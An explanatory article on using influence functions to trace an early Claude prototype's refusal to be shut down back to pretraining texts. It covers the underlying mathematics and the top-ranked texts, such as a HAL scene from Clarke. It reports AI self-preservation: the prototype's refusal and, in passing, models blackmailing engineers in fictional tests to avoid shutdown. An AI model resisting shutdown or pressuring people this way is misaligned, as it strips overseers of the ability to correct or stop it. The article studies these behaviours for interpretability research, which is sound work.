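# Tracing AI self-preservation statements to training documents with influence functions

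## What it means to trace a model's answer to its training text

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, published an exchange between a tester and an early prototype of Claude. The tester told the assistant that the experiment was over and that the team had to shut it down but needed its consent first. The assistant called this unfortunate news and refused, writing, "I would prefer to continue existing and learning." It added that it enjoyed living and did not want to stop, even though its existence depended on the experiment.

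Language models learn to write from text that people wrote, so an answer like this one must come from that text in some way. Training-data attribution methods estimate how much particular training texts contributed to a model's output. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied one such method to the refusal in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. A scene with the computer HAL and a story of a man dying of thirst ranked near the top of the resulting list of training texts.

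It has since become more urgent to know where such behaviour comes from. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe models from across the industry that blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as believing the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description covers novels and film scripts, but also news stories and essays by safety researchers about the risks they fear. If the essays are to blame, people who write about AI risk are helping to produce it, but they are much less responsible if the behaviour comes from novels or from stories without machines.

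### Pretraining, fine-tuning and personas

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. Developers take a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make it better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The model writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text, and repeating.

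Predicting text well takes more than knowledge of grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. A model that continues the story plausibly needs some understanding of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

After pretraining alone, a model continues documents and has no particular tendency to help anyone. It can still act as a rough assistant if the input is written as a dialogue. Marks and colleagues describe an early set-up that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the model continued in the same way. Developers now also fine-tune the model by training it on dialogues, reinforcing the replies they like and discouraging the rest. The prototype that refused consent had been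 fine-tuned, but Grosse and colleagues ran their calculations on pretrained models and pretraining text, so their search did not cover whatever fine-tuning contributed to the refusal.

On one popular account, the persona links pretraining to fine-tuning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends is still one persona. Guessing who is speaking makes the next sentence easier to predict, so training a model to predict text well encourages it to learn what many kinds of speaker are like. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many speakers, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Shanahan,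 McDonell and Reynolds had made a similar case in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which describes models as playing characters. They pointed out that the rogue AI that attacks humans to protect itself is a stock character in science fiction, so a suitable prompt will get a model to play one.

### Why reading the answer is not enough

Nobody can tell from the words of the refusal which part of this history produced them. Grosse and colleagues point out that any particular output could have come about in many ways, from plain memorisation to creative problem solving. *Influence functions*, a forum post on their work, gives two possible explanations for the shutdown case. The model may have generalised that asking to stay on is a good strategy for pursuing some goal, or texts in which AIs ask to stay on may simply be common in the corpus.

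Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much either. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, fails to guess it, and asks what it was. If the person regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well, because it hadn't chosen one before being asked what it was. The model might produce an explanation of its refusal in the same way. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns that a reason a model gives afterwards may be a confabulation, generated only once the choice is already in the model's input.

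### Five candidate sources

The simplest explanation for a model's statement that it doesn't want to be shut down is that it copied the answer. The training data may contain a character who refuses to be shut down in nearly the same words, and the model may have reproduced that passage or spliced several together. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) notes that in this case the most influential texts should express near-identical thoughts. If they shared only a theme with the answer, that would suggest that the model had learned something more abstract.

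Fiction about AIs could have shaped the model's answer without supplying its wording. An assistant learns early in fine-tuning that it is an AI, and Marks and colleagues expect it to draw on how AIs behave in its training corpus, which includes poor role models such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. The highest-ranked documents would then be scenes in which a machine talks, has feelings of some kind and faces its own end, and they would share little wording with the answer.

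The refusal may come from stories of human survival. Most of the speakers in the corpus are people, and the Assistant seems to borrow from them freely. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives a further reason to take the idea seriously, since it describes an assistant picking up traits from stories about human characters alone. If the refusal did come from survival stories, the influential texts should feature castaways, patients and people in danger, and no computers.

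AI-risk writing, meaning non-fiction that argues or describes how advanced AI might harm people, differs from a story in that it gives reasons. Switching off a machine stops it from achieving almost any goal, so a capable machine has some reason to prevent that. Researchers have studied the problem formally for years; *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts the Off-Switch Game of 2017, an analysis of when a rational agent would let a human interrupt it. A model might pick up from such work the claim that advanced AIs resist shutdown, and then act on it when playing an advanced AI. In that case, articles, papers and forum posts should rank high in influence. One might also expect a different tone, because this literature discusses goals and obstacles, whereas the prototype talked about enjoying life.

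The explanation that would worry people most is that the model itself is planning, and refuses a shutdown because it has worked out that the shutdown would defeat some aim it has. Grosse and colleagues suggest that training texts about complex plans might then show up as influential. But they also note that a general ability to plan could rest on many texts that each contribute a little, so none would rank near the top. Finding no texts about planning is therefore only weak evidence against planning. It is also unclear whose planning it would be. Marks and colleagues describe views ranging from one in which the Assistant character does all the planning, as a character in a novel might, to one in which the underlying model has its own aims and only plays the character. A list of influential texts would probably look much the same on either view.

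These sources can mix. A newspaper article on AI risk may retell the plot of a film, and a novel may contain a lecture on machine goals, so a person still has to read the texts and decide how to classify them. A model could also carry out a plan that it learned from an essay.

### What would change if the text were different

A text influenced the refusal if changing its presence in the training corpus would have made the refusal more or less likely. For example, suppose the developers had added one more copy of a certain story, or left the story out, and trained the model again from the start with everything else the same. The story's influence is the change this would have made to the probability that the model refused consent when the tester asked. This counterfactual concerns only one particular answer to one particular prompt, a pair that researchers in this field call the query.

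Answering the question directly is infeasible because it would require a full training run for every text in the corpus. An influence function is a formula that estimates the answer from a single trained model by calculating the effect of giving one text slightly more weight. The resulting number, the text's influence score, can be positive or negative.

Searching for training texts that resemble a model's answer is different from attribution, though the two are easy to confuse. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches an open model's entire training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens, for exact matches with phrases in its output, and returns them in under five seconds. In one example, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", from a Tolkien-style story the model wrote, leads to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The tool is useful for spotting copied wording,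 but Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents it finds as causes of the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler search, which ranks training texts by how similar they are to the output in the model's internal representation, and gives the same warning under the words "Similarity not causation".

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroboration from contribution. A text corroborates an output if it supports what the output says, and contributes to the output if training on the text helped produce it. Their running example is a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. Any astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer, even if the model never trained on it. A text can also contribute without corroborating,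 and methods that measure contribution sometimes pick out texts with no evident connection to the subject.

In the shutdown case too, a document's resemblance to the model's answer could be a poor guide to its influence. A maintenance manual might use the words "shut down" on every page and still make the refusal less likely, since machines in manuals go off when someone turns the key. A desert story with hardly a phrase in common with the refusal might make it more likely. To learn whether a kind of writing gives models a kind of behaviour, we have to ask how the behaviour would change if that writing were added to or removed from the training data.

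An influence function estimates the effect of one text at a time, but people worry about the combined effect of thousands of texts about AI risk. The effect of removing all of them may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one, because when one essay is removed, the model may still learn the same thing from the others.

### A statement and a disposition

The prototype's refusal is a self-preservation statement, meaning output that expresses a wish to keep running or objects to a shutdown. Such a statement differs from a deceptive disposition, which is a stable tendency to mislead people about one's aims or conduct. The refusal is odd evidence of deception because it is so frank, and a model trying to hide its aims would presumably have consented.

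Shkolnikov reserves "deceit" for an output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. The refusal may well be untrue, in that the model doesn't enjoy living, but nothing in the exchange suggests an attempt to mislead. Self-preservation can also appear without deception when researchers produce it deliberately. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to argue for their own continued operation, by citing things like the working relationships and unfinished work that a shutdown would destroy. A judge gave one of the resulting conversations 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, and found clear advocacy but no refusal or deception.

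A model can produce output that looks deceptive without having a disposition to deceive. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to announce an insider trade and another to decide whether to say it will admit the trade. A quarter of the time it promises a crime and a cover-up, but it has not chosen the lie for its effect on anyone. Evidence of a real tendency would have to show that false answers become more likely when they benefit the system. He also considers a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. He argues from this that deception a model learned from its training data did not originate in the model. That seems right, but critics of AI-risk writing fear exactly this, that the training data will supply the script.

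A model's statement about self-preservation is also weak evidence that it has a stable wish to survive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* scores a small model's answers to shutdown questions and cautions that a preference for staying on does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, motive or intention. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preserving behavior rather than statements. It concludes that their highly salient scenarios cannot yet distinguish a model protecting itself as a means to some end from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario.

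The statement still matters. In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse conceded that the prototype had no means of preventing its own shutdown. But he explained that a model continues from whatever it has already written, so a wish to avoid shutdown that appears early in a long chain of reasoning could affect what the model does much later, when it may be in a position to act.

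An influence score, however, measures a training text's effect on only one answer. To trace a deceptive disposition, researchers would need queries in which a model misleads someone, ideally several that differ mainly in how much the model gains by lying. They would then have to check whether AI-risk writing is among the most influential texts for those queries. Texts that made the prototype more likely to refuse consent may not have made it more likely to lie.

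## How influence scores are calculated for a language model

Statisticians developed the idea behind influence scores in the 1970s to check whether a few unusual data points were distorting their results. An estimator is a rule that turns a dataset into an estimate, such as "take the average". In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator, which measures how fast the estimate changes as one data point gains weight.

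A data point's influence on an average is the difference between that point and the current average. Suppose ten people earn $30,000 a year on average and someone who earns $1,030,000 joins them. The newcomer's influence is $1,000,000. One person has a tenth of the weight of the original ten, so the formula predicts that the average will rise by $100,000. It actually rises by about $90,900. The formula overestimates because it assumes the average rises at a constant rate as the newcomer's weight increases, when the rise actually slows. The error shrinks as the dataset grows.

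Machine learning researchers took up the idea much later. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, treated training as the estimator and the model's parameters as the estimate. In one test, they trained a simple model on the records of diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included only 24 children under ten, and Koh and Liang deleted 20 who had not returned. Three of the remaining four had returned. The model then made wrong predictions about many other children. For one of these children, Koh and Liang calculated how much each training patient had influenced the prediction. The four children left in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Reading the model's parameters would not have revealed this, because 14 of its 127 features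 had a larger weight than the one for being a child.

### From the training objective to a score

Pretraining adjusts the parameters, written θ, to make the loss small. The loss of a text z, written L(z, θ), is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text, so a text that the model predicts well has a low loss. The training objective is the average loss over all N training texts:

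J(θ) = (1/N) · Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

To see what one particular text z contributes, add its loss once more with a small weight ε:

J(θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N gives the objective for a corpus with one more copy of z, and setting it to −1/N gives the objective with one copy removed. For each value of ε, some parameter values minimize the objective. The influence of z on the parameters is the rate at which these values change as ε increases from zero.

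At the best setting, the gradient of the objective is zero, because otherwise a small step could still reduce the loss. Giving z some weight adds ε·∇L(z) to the gradient, where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the text's own loss. The parameters therefore have to shift until the gradient of the original objective has changed by the opposite amount. For a small shift Δθ, that gradient changes by H·Δθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the objective's second derivatives. So H·Δθ = −ε·∇L(z), and the shift is

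Δθ = −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The question about the shutdown case concerns an answer, though, and not the parameters. Grosse and colleagues therefore measure the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, given the prompt. If q is the gradient of this log-probability, a small shift in the parameters changes it by q·Δθ. The loss is a negative log-probability, so −∇L(z) is the same thing as r, the gradient of the training text's own log-probability. The minus signs disappear, and the change in the answer's log-probability per unit of ε is

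q · H⁻¹ · r

Here q represents which parameter changes would make the answer more likely, and r represents which changes would make the training text more likely. If the two are similar, learning the text also makes the model more likely to give the answer. Koh and Liang explain the matrix between them as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training data. The matrix gives little weight to parameter changes that would worsen the model's predictions on many other texts, and a lot of weight to changes that would hardly affect them.

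Under the formula, a text the model already predicts almost perfectly can't have much influence, however relevant it looks, because its r is close to zero.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and its curvature matrix has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small change to the first parameter then raises the loss on the existing training data four times as much as an equal change to the second. (The curvature matrix is called G from here on, because calculations for language models use a close relative of the Hessian.) The gradient of the answer's log-probability is q = (2, 1). Text A has the gradient r = (2, 0), so training on it changes only the first parameter, and text B has r = (0, 3), so training on it changes only the second.

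Multiplying the gradients without the curvature gives text A a score of 2·2 + 1·0 = 4 and text B a score of 2·0 + 1·3 = 3, so A appears more influential. With the curvature included, an extra copy of A moves the first parameter by only 2/4 = 0.5 per unit of weight, which raises the answer's log-probability by 2·0.5 = 1. An extra copy of B moves the second parameter by 3, which raises the log-probability by 1·3 = 3, so B is more influential. A has less effect because many other texts depend on the first parameter, which limits how far it moves when A is added.

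The same thing happens in real models. Grosse and colleagues ran the shutdown query on their smallest model (810 million parameters) and searched 100,000 training texts with and without the curvature matrix. Without it, the top result was a rambling transcript of a craft tutorial about pockets and photo mats. With it, the top result was a talk about the 300 Spartans, which at least shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the refusal. For a query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of the top 50 texts contained relevant keywords with the matrix, compared with 10 without it.

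*Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the inverse curvature reduces the weight of parameter directions in which a small change would strongly alter the model's predictions on its reference data, so what remains is more specific to the behaviour in question. Many texts presumably have large gradients for reasons such as odd formatting or garbled speech, and these gradients overlap a little with almost any query.

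### Networks without a unique optimum

The derivation assumed that there is exactly one best setting of the parameters and that training has reached it. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) gives the formal condition that the objective must be strictly convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Large neural networks don't meet this condition because they usually have many settings that fit the data equally well, which makes the objective flat in some directions. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, partly to save money and partly because further training can make a network worse on new data.

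The formula can fail when a curvature is zero or negative. If the second parameter in the example had a curvature of 0, the calculation would divide by zero and text B would have no finite score. If the curvature were −1, which can happen away from a minimum, B's score would be −3, so B would appear to make the answer less likely when it makes it more likely.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for a question that the calculation does answer in such networks. They start from the finished model, with parameters θˢ, however early its training stopped. They then look for the parameters θ that minimise a different objective:

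average mismatch between the predictions of θ and θˢ + ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises the new model when its predictions on the training data differ from the finished model's. Bae and colleagues measure this difference with a Bregman divergence, which is zero when the predictions agree and grows as they differ more. For the loss that language models use, minimising this term amounts to training on the finished model's predictions instead of the original text. The second term is the extra weight on text z, as before. The last term penalises distance from the finished parameters, and λ, the damping, sets the strength of this penalty.

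When ε is zero, the finished model is the only optimum of this objective, since any other setting pays at least the distance penalty. The solution as a function of ε is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF ("proximal" because it stays close to where it started). The argument from the previous derivation now goes through. In place of H it yields G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. G is a version of the Hessian that treats the network's predictions as changing in straight lines when its parameters change. Its curvature is never negative, so adding a positive λ guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. The score becomes

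q · (G + λI)⁻¹ · r

and it gives the exact rate at which the answer's log-probability would start to change under the PBRF.

The PBRF fixes the mathematical problem by answering a different question from retraining. Retraining would show what the model would be like if it had never seen the text. The PBRF describes how the finished model would change if the text gained a little weight while the model's other predictions stayed as close as possible to what they were. Bae and colleagues call three parts of the difference "gaps" rather than errors, because they come from this change of question. First, retraining starts from random parameters, while the PBRF starts from trained ones. Second, the PBRF adds a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. Third, retraining a network that had stopped early also changes it by training it for longer. They argue that this third gap is a nuisance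 for anyone who wants to know what one text did, so influence functions may even be the better tool in that respect. They count two other parts as true errors, which come from using a linear approximation and from solving the equations only approximately. They found these errors much smaller than the gaps, but that does not show how well the scores agree with actual retraining.

A reader of the forum post *Influence functions* asked why the PBRF matters if the aim is to find out which texts a model relied on. A reply conceded that this approximation would not capture a sudden change that some data caused partway through training. The method could therefore miss the origins of the refusal. Suppose that early in pretraining a model learned from a few novels that machines can talk and have wishes, and that everything it later read about AI built on this. The calculation would show only how much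 another such novel adds at the end of training, which may be very little.

### What the damping changes

In the two-parameter example, damping adds λ to both curvatures. Text A's score becomes 4/(4 + λ) and text B's becomes 3/(1 + λ).

| Damping λ | Score of text A | Score of text B | More influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 2.40 | B |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.50 | B |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.33 | equal |
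| 20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | A |

Both scores fall as λ rises, but B's falls faster, because λ adds relatively more to a small curvature than to a large one. Above λ = 8, A has the higher score again. With a very large λ, the original curvatures hardly matter, and the ranking is the same as with the plain product of gradients. Damping can therefore change the ranking of the texts as well as the size of their scores. The value of λ determines how far the imagined model may move from the finished one, and we can't work out the right value from the texts or the answer.

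According to Bae and colleagues, more damping keeps the parameters close to where they started, which makes the straight-line approximation more accurate and the equations easier to solve, but it also makes the PBRF a poorer substitute for retraining. Grosse and colleagues set λ separately for each layer of the network, at a tenth of the layer's average curvature. If we treat the example as one layer, its average curvature is 2.5, so the rule gives λ = 0.25 and text B ranks above text A. Text A would rank above text B again only if λ were more than 32 times as large.

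It is unclear how much this matters in practice, especially for large models. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of several attribution methods and compared the results with models retrained on parts of the data. In one case, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the agreement with retraining. The best settings also differed between models and datasets. Wang and colleagues found that setting λ to a fixed point in the range of curvatures, such as the median, did not work consistently. This is a reason for some caution about the one-tenth rule, which also ties λ to the curvatures by a fixed recipe, although they did not test that rule. They propose a way to choose λ without retraining, which usually came close to the best value. The models they tested were far smaller than the ones Grosse and colleagues studied.

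The choice of λ mattered less in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), which used the same kind of approximate curvature as Grosse and colleagues on a small image classifier. Over a twentyfold range of λ, the accuracy of two of the four methods compared hardly changed, and the other two were somewhat less stable. A text that leads a list by a wide margin probably keeps its place under any reasonable damping, but small score differences between neighbouring texts are less reliable.

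### Making the inverse affordable

The two-parameter example needed two divisions. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the largest that Grosse and colleagues studied, the full curvature matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided writing the matrix down by repeated approximation. This works, but it can take thousands of steps for every query, and each step requires at least as much computation as a gradient.

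Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which researchers originally developed to speed up training. It replaces the curvature matrix with an approximation that is much easier to invert.

The approximation starts by treating the layers of the network as independent. This sets every matrix entry that links parameters in different layers to zero, leaving a separate block for each layer. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues calculate influence only through the MLP layers, which hold most of the parameters, and they acknowledge that this probably misses some patterns.

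The blocks are still far too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries. For one token, the gradient for a single weight is the activation at the weight's input multiplied by the gradient at its output. The block's entry for a pair of weights is the average product of their gradients, so it averages the product of two input activations and two output gradients. EK-FAC assumes that the inputs and outputs vary independently, which lets it average the input product and the output product separately and multiply the results. Two matrices, one 1,000 by 1,000 and the other 4,000 by 4,000, then replace the whole block. Together they have 17 million entries, nearly a million times fewer. This way of combining two matrices is called a Kronecker product, and its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two smaller inverses.

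The independence assumption is crude, and the eigenvalue correction reduces the resulting error. A curvature matrix has perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, along which it acts by multiplication. The multiplier for each direction, its eigenvalue, is the curvature in that direction. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors that the two small matrices imply but replaces their eigenvalues with the average squared gradient along each direction, measured on sample texts. These gradients are computed for tokens sampled from the model's predicted probabilities, not the actual next tokens, because G depends on those probabilities.

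The correction is especially useful for text, because a text's gradient is a sum over all its tokens. For a text of 512 tokens, the curvature would be 512 times that of a single token if the tokens' contributions were unrelated, and 512² times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues suspect that real text falls in between, with directions that encode grammar closer to 512 and directions that encode the topic closer to 512². They fit the two small matrices as if the tokens were unrelated, but measure the eigenvalues with the gradient of the whole text, so the curvature along each direction is right on average.

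After this preparation, the program inverts the matrix as in the two-parameter example, but with many more parameters. It rotates the gradient into the new directions, divides each component by its eigenvalue plus λ, and rotates the result back. It fits the matrices and eigenvalues only once for each model. For each query, it calculates (G + λI)⁻¹·q once and multiplies the result by the gradient of every candidate training text. Most of the remaining computation goes into the training texts' gradients, so Grosse and colleagues had to limit how many texts they searched.

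In his talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse said his team first thought of EK-FAC as a naive baseline because it seemed too fast to be accurate. But it matched the PBRF about as well as the slower method did. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting each of the small matrices into two blocks and ignoring the links between them. When they tried this on the smallest model, it slightly lowered the agreement with the full calculation.

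A more basic limit is that G assumes predictions change linearly, so it can't represent learning that requires several parts of the network to change together. Grosse and colleagues give the example of induction heads, which are circuits that continue a pattern by copying from earlier in the text. If a model learned to play a self-preserving machine through this kind of coordinated change, the scores might not show which texts caused the change.

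### How to read a score

The formula gives a rate of change per unit of weight, but one extra copy of a text adds a weight of 1/N. Grosse and colleagues interpret their reported scores on the scale of one added copy. A score of 1 means that adding the text to the training data once more would raise the log-probability of the answer by 1, multiplying its probability by e, or about 2.72. A score of 0.1 multiplies the probability by about 1.105, and a score of −0.1 multiplies it by about 0.905.

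These effects apply to the answer as a whole, so the effect on each word is small. The prototype's refusal is 58 words long, so a text with a score of 0.1 would raise the probability of each word by an average of less than 0.2 per cent, which nobody reading the output would notice. Grosse and colleagues found that scores above 0.1 were rare, and no text scored above 1 in the eight queries for which they plotted the distribution. They conclude that the answers they examined came from the combined contributions of many texts, since producing a whole answer takes far more than a few points of log-probability.

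A score also depends heavily on the query. For a query that continues the Gettysburg Address, the top text contained the speech and scored 0.452, which multiplies the probability of the continuation by about 1.57. For a query that completes the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the top text was a book review that quotes the line in full, and it scored 0.009. The Tolstoy line is much shorter, and it probably appeared so often in the training data that one more copy would barely change the model's prediction. A low top score therefore does not mean that the search failed. Scores are most useful for comparing texts within a single query.

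An influence score estimates a document's effect on the probability of one exact answer. A dry essay on why machines might resist shutdown could therefore make refusals in general more likely and still score poorly, if it makes the prototype's chatty refusal less likely than a blunt one. Finding out which documents encourage refusal in general would require averaging scores over many differently worded refusals and, ideally, subtracting the scores for answers that consent to shutdown.

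Because the calculation leaves out fine-tuning, Grosse and colleagues claim only that their results show which texts helped put an answer into the model's initial repertoire.

### Splitting a score by layer and token

Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, the influence score is a sum of contributions from each layer. The gradient of a training text is a sum over its tokens, so the score can be split by token too.

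The two-parameter example can show both if each parameter is its own layer, λ is 1, and a text has three tokens whose gradients are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (−1, 0).

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Layer total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Token total | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.9 |

Grosse and colleagues produce the same kind of table for real texts, with 512 tokens and the layers grouped into nine blocks. For the 52-billion-parameter model, influence averaged over the 500 most influential texts for each of 50 queries was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest. But for individual queries, it was concentrated in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and mostly in the middle layers for mathematics, code and role-play.

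Researchers also ranked texts by the contribution of only some of the layers. For a query about measuring inflation, ranking by the upper layers and by the lower layers each turned up a text containing the answer, "Consumer Price Index". Ranking by the middle layers turned up an article on trade deficits, personal income and consumer confidence that never used the phrase. Many earlier studies calculated influence only for the last layer to save time, and would probably have missed texts like the article on trade deficits.

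Deleting a word changes the gradients of the other tokens too, so removing the third token in the table, which contributes −0.4, would not necessarily raise the text's score to 2.3. What the network computes at each position depends on all the earlier tokens, and the gradient there also depends on how well the network predicts the later ones. If the network stores information about a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may receive a large positive or negative score that is due to the whole sentence. Grosse and colleagues warn that the sign of a single token's score is hard to interpret, and say they learned little from it.

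Scores also appear one position early, because the model learns to predict each token while processing the one before it. If the phrase "President George Washington" is influential because of the word "George", the score appears on "President".

Grosse and colleagues tried another method that comes closer to measuring the effect of each word. It estimates how the score would change if one token were dropped as a prediction target or replaced with a blank in the input. For a query about what water consists of, the simple split highlighted the word "of" in the top text, while the alternative highlighted "water" as an input and "hydrogen" as a prediction. In the story of the man dying of thirst, the simple split highlighted words such as "he" and "well", and the alternative highlighted "monster" and "anything to drink". The simple split can still show roughly which part of a long text matters,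 but it doesn't reliably show which individual words do.

Grosse and colleagues also use the token scores to decide which texts to show. They noticed that texts whose influence was concentrated in very few tokens often had no apparent connection to the query. To filter these out, they compute a ratio that equals 1 when a single token carries all the influence and about 0.04 when 512 tokens share it equally. They mark a text as spurious if the ratio exceeds two-thirds, so influence that is split equally must cover at least three tokens for the text to pass. Unless they say otherwise, the "top" text they present for a query is the highest-ranked one that passes the filter. They don't know whether the excluded texts reflect errors in the calculation or real influences that people find hard to recognise.

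## The answer that refused shutdown and the texts it was traced to

Grosse and colleagues traced the words of the refusal in four smaller pretrained models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, because the model that wrote it was too large for the calculation. They aren't sure how far the results apply to the full-sized assistant, since the influential texts changed so much from one model size to the next.

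The candidate texts were 512-token pieces of the pretraining corpus, each about a page long. The cuts can fall anywhere, so most pieces start partway through a document and some join two unrelated documents. The search covered at least 10 million pieces, only a fraction of the corpus. For this query, Grosse and colleagues print the ten most influential texts for the smallest and largest models but not their scores, so readers can't tell how much higher the first text scored than the tenth.

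### The smallest model's top ten

For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential text is a page about how the Church of England in the American colonies became the Episcopal Church after the Revolution. The second is a news analysis of a failing coalition government in Israel. Others cover stock-market analysis, the future of jobs, arsenic in the wells of Bangladesh, a woman's career in technology, NATO's expansion and the budget rules of the US Senate. The list also includes a string of spam comments advertising cannabis oil and a conversation in which a being called Tom explains why souls come to Earth.

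These texts share vocabulary. Nine of the ten contain the word "existing", and three contain "continue existing", a slightly unusual phrase that also appears in the prototype. In one, the Israeli government has no right to continue existing without a majority, and in another, jobs must find new niches if they are to continue existing. The cannabis spam lacks "existing" but contains "as long as" and "I understand", which both occur in the refusal. Grosse and colleagues report that the influence of these texts comes mostly from the overlapping words, and that the same phrases recur throughout the top 100. Only Tom's lecture on souls has much connection to the subject, and it too may be there for its wording.

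The smallest model seems to have learned little from these texts beyond which words go together. If Grosse and colleagues had studied only this model, they would have learned almost nothing about where the stated wish to keep existing came from.

### The largest model's top ten

The top text for the 52-billion-parameter model comes from *2010: Odyssey Two*, Arthur C. Clarke's sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL, the ship's computer, is counting down to an engine firing as the crew prepare to leave it behind. It says that it enjoys working with human beings. When the scientist Chandra whispers that the crew have to go, HAL says it is sorry they can't stay and asks for the reasons in order of importance. Grosse and colleagues describe HAL as expressing loneliness and pleading with the crew. This is a bit stronger than the scene, where another crew member guesses that HAL is lonely and HAL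 only asks for an explanation. In his talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse pointed out that HAL isn't trying to prevent a shutdown. The tone is still very close to the prototype's, since both machines are polite, regretful and fond of what they do. Chandra seems less open than HAL, as he puts off explaining everything until later.

The second-ranked text is about a man in the desert who is too weak to crawl. A large rattlesnake is watching him, and he reflects that a bite would at least kill him faster than thirst. He resolves to face his end, but then starts to hope that the snake won't bite and that somebody may be nearby. He drinks windscreen-wiper fluid so that he can call out.

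The passage comes from a long joke about a snake called Nate. *The greatest joke ever told*, a post on the Straight Dope message board, contains it almost word for word, and the snake introduces himself soon afterwards. *Longest Joke in the World*, in the USC Digital Folklore Archives, records a version that a student heard over a four-hour car ride, with the punchline "better Nate than lever". According to TV Tropes' *The Longest Joke in the World*, the written version is more than 10,000 words long, and the snake asks the man to kill him because he is weary of guarding a lever that would end humanity.

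The joke as a whole is therefore an odd example of a survival story, but the influence score covers only the passage the search picked out, which ends a few lines before the snake speaks. The passage's influence probably came from the man's thoughts about dying or the style of the narration, not from the talking snake. A perfectly memorised text would have had little influence, so the high rank also suggests that the model hadn't memorised the joke, although copies circulate online.

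The third text is a dialogue among a Circle, a Square and a Triangle about beings who live on a line and can't perceive a second dimension. The Circle shows how a visitor from a plane could spin one of these beings around, which would look like a miracle. The shapes also discuss what it takes to exist and what the line beings can be conscious of, but nobody is in danger, and the text seems to have little in common with the refusal.

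The fourth is a political blog. Its writer attacks a US intelligence estimate on the jihadist movement line by line, and one quoted line refers to the movement's "dependence on the continuation of Muslim-related conflicts". The prototype wrote that its existence "depends on the continuation of this experiment". This looks like the same kind of match as the smallest model's, with slightly more shared grammar.

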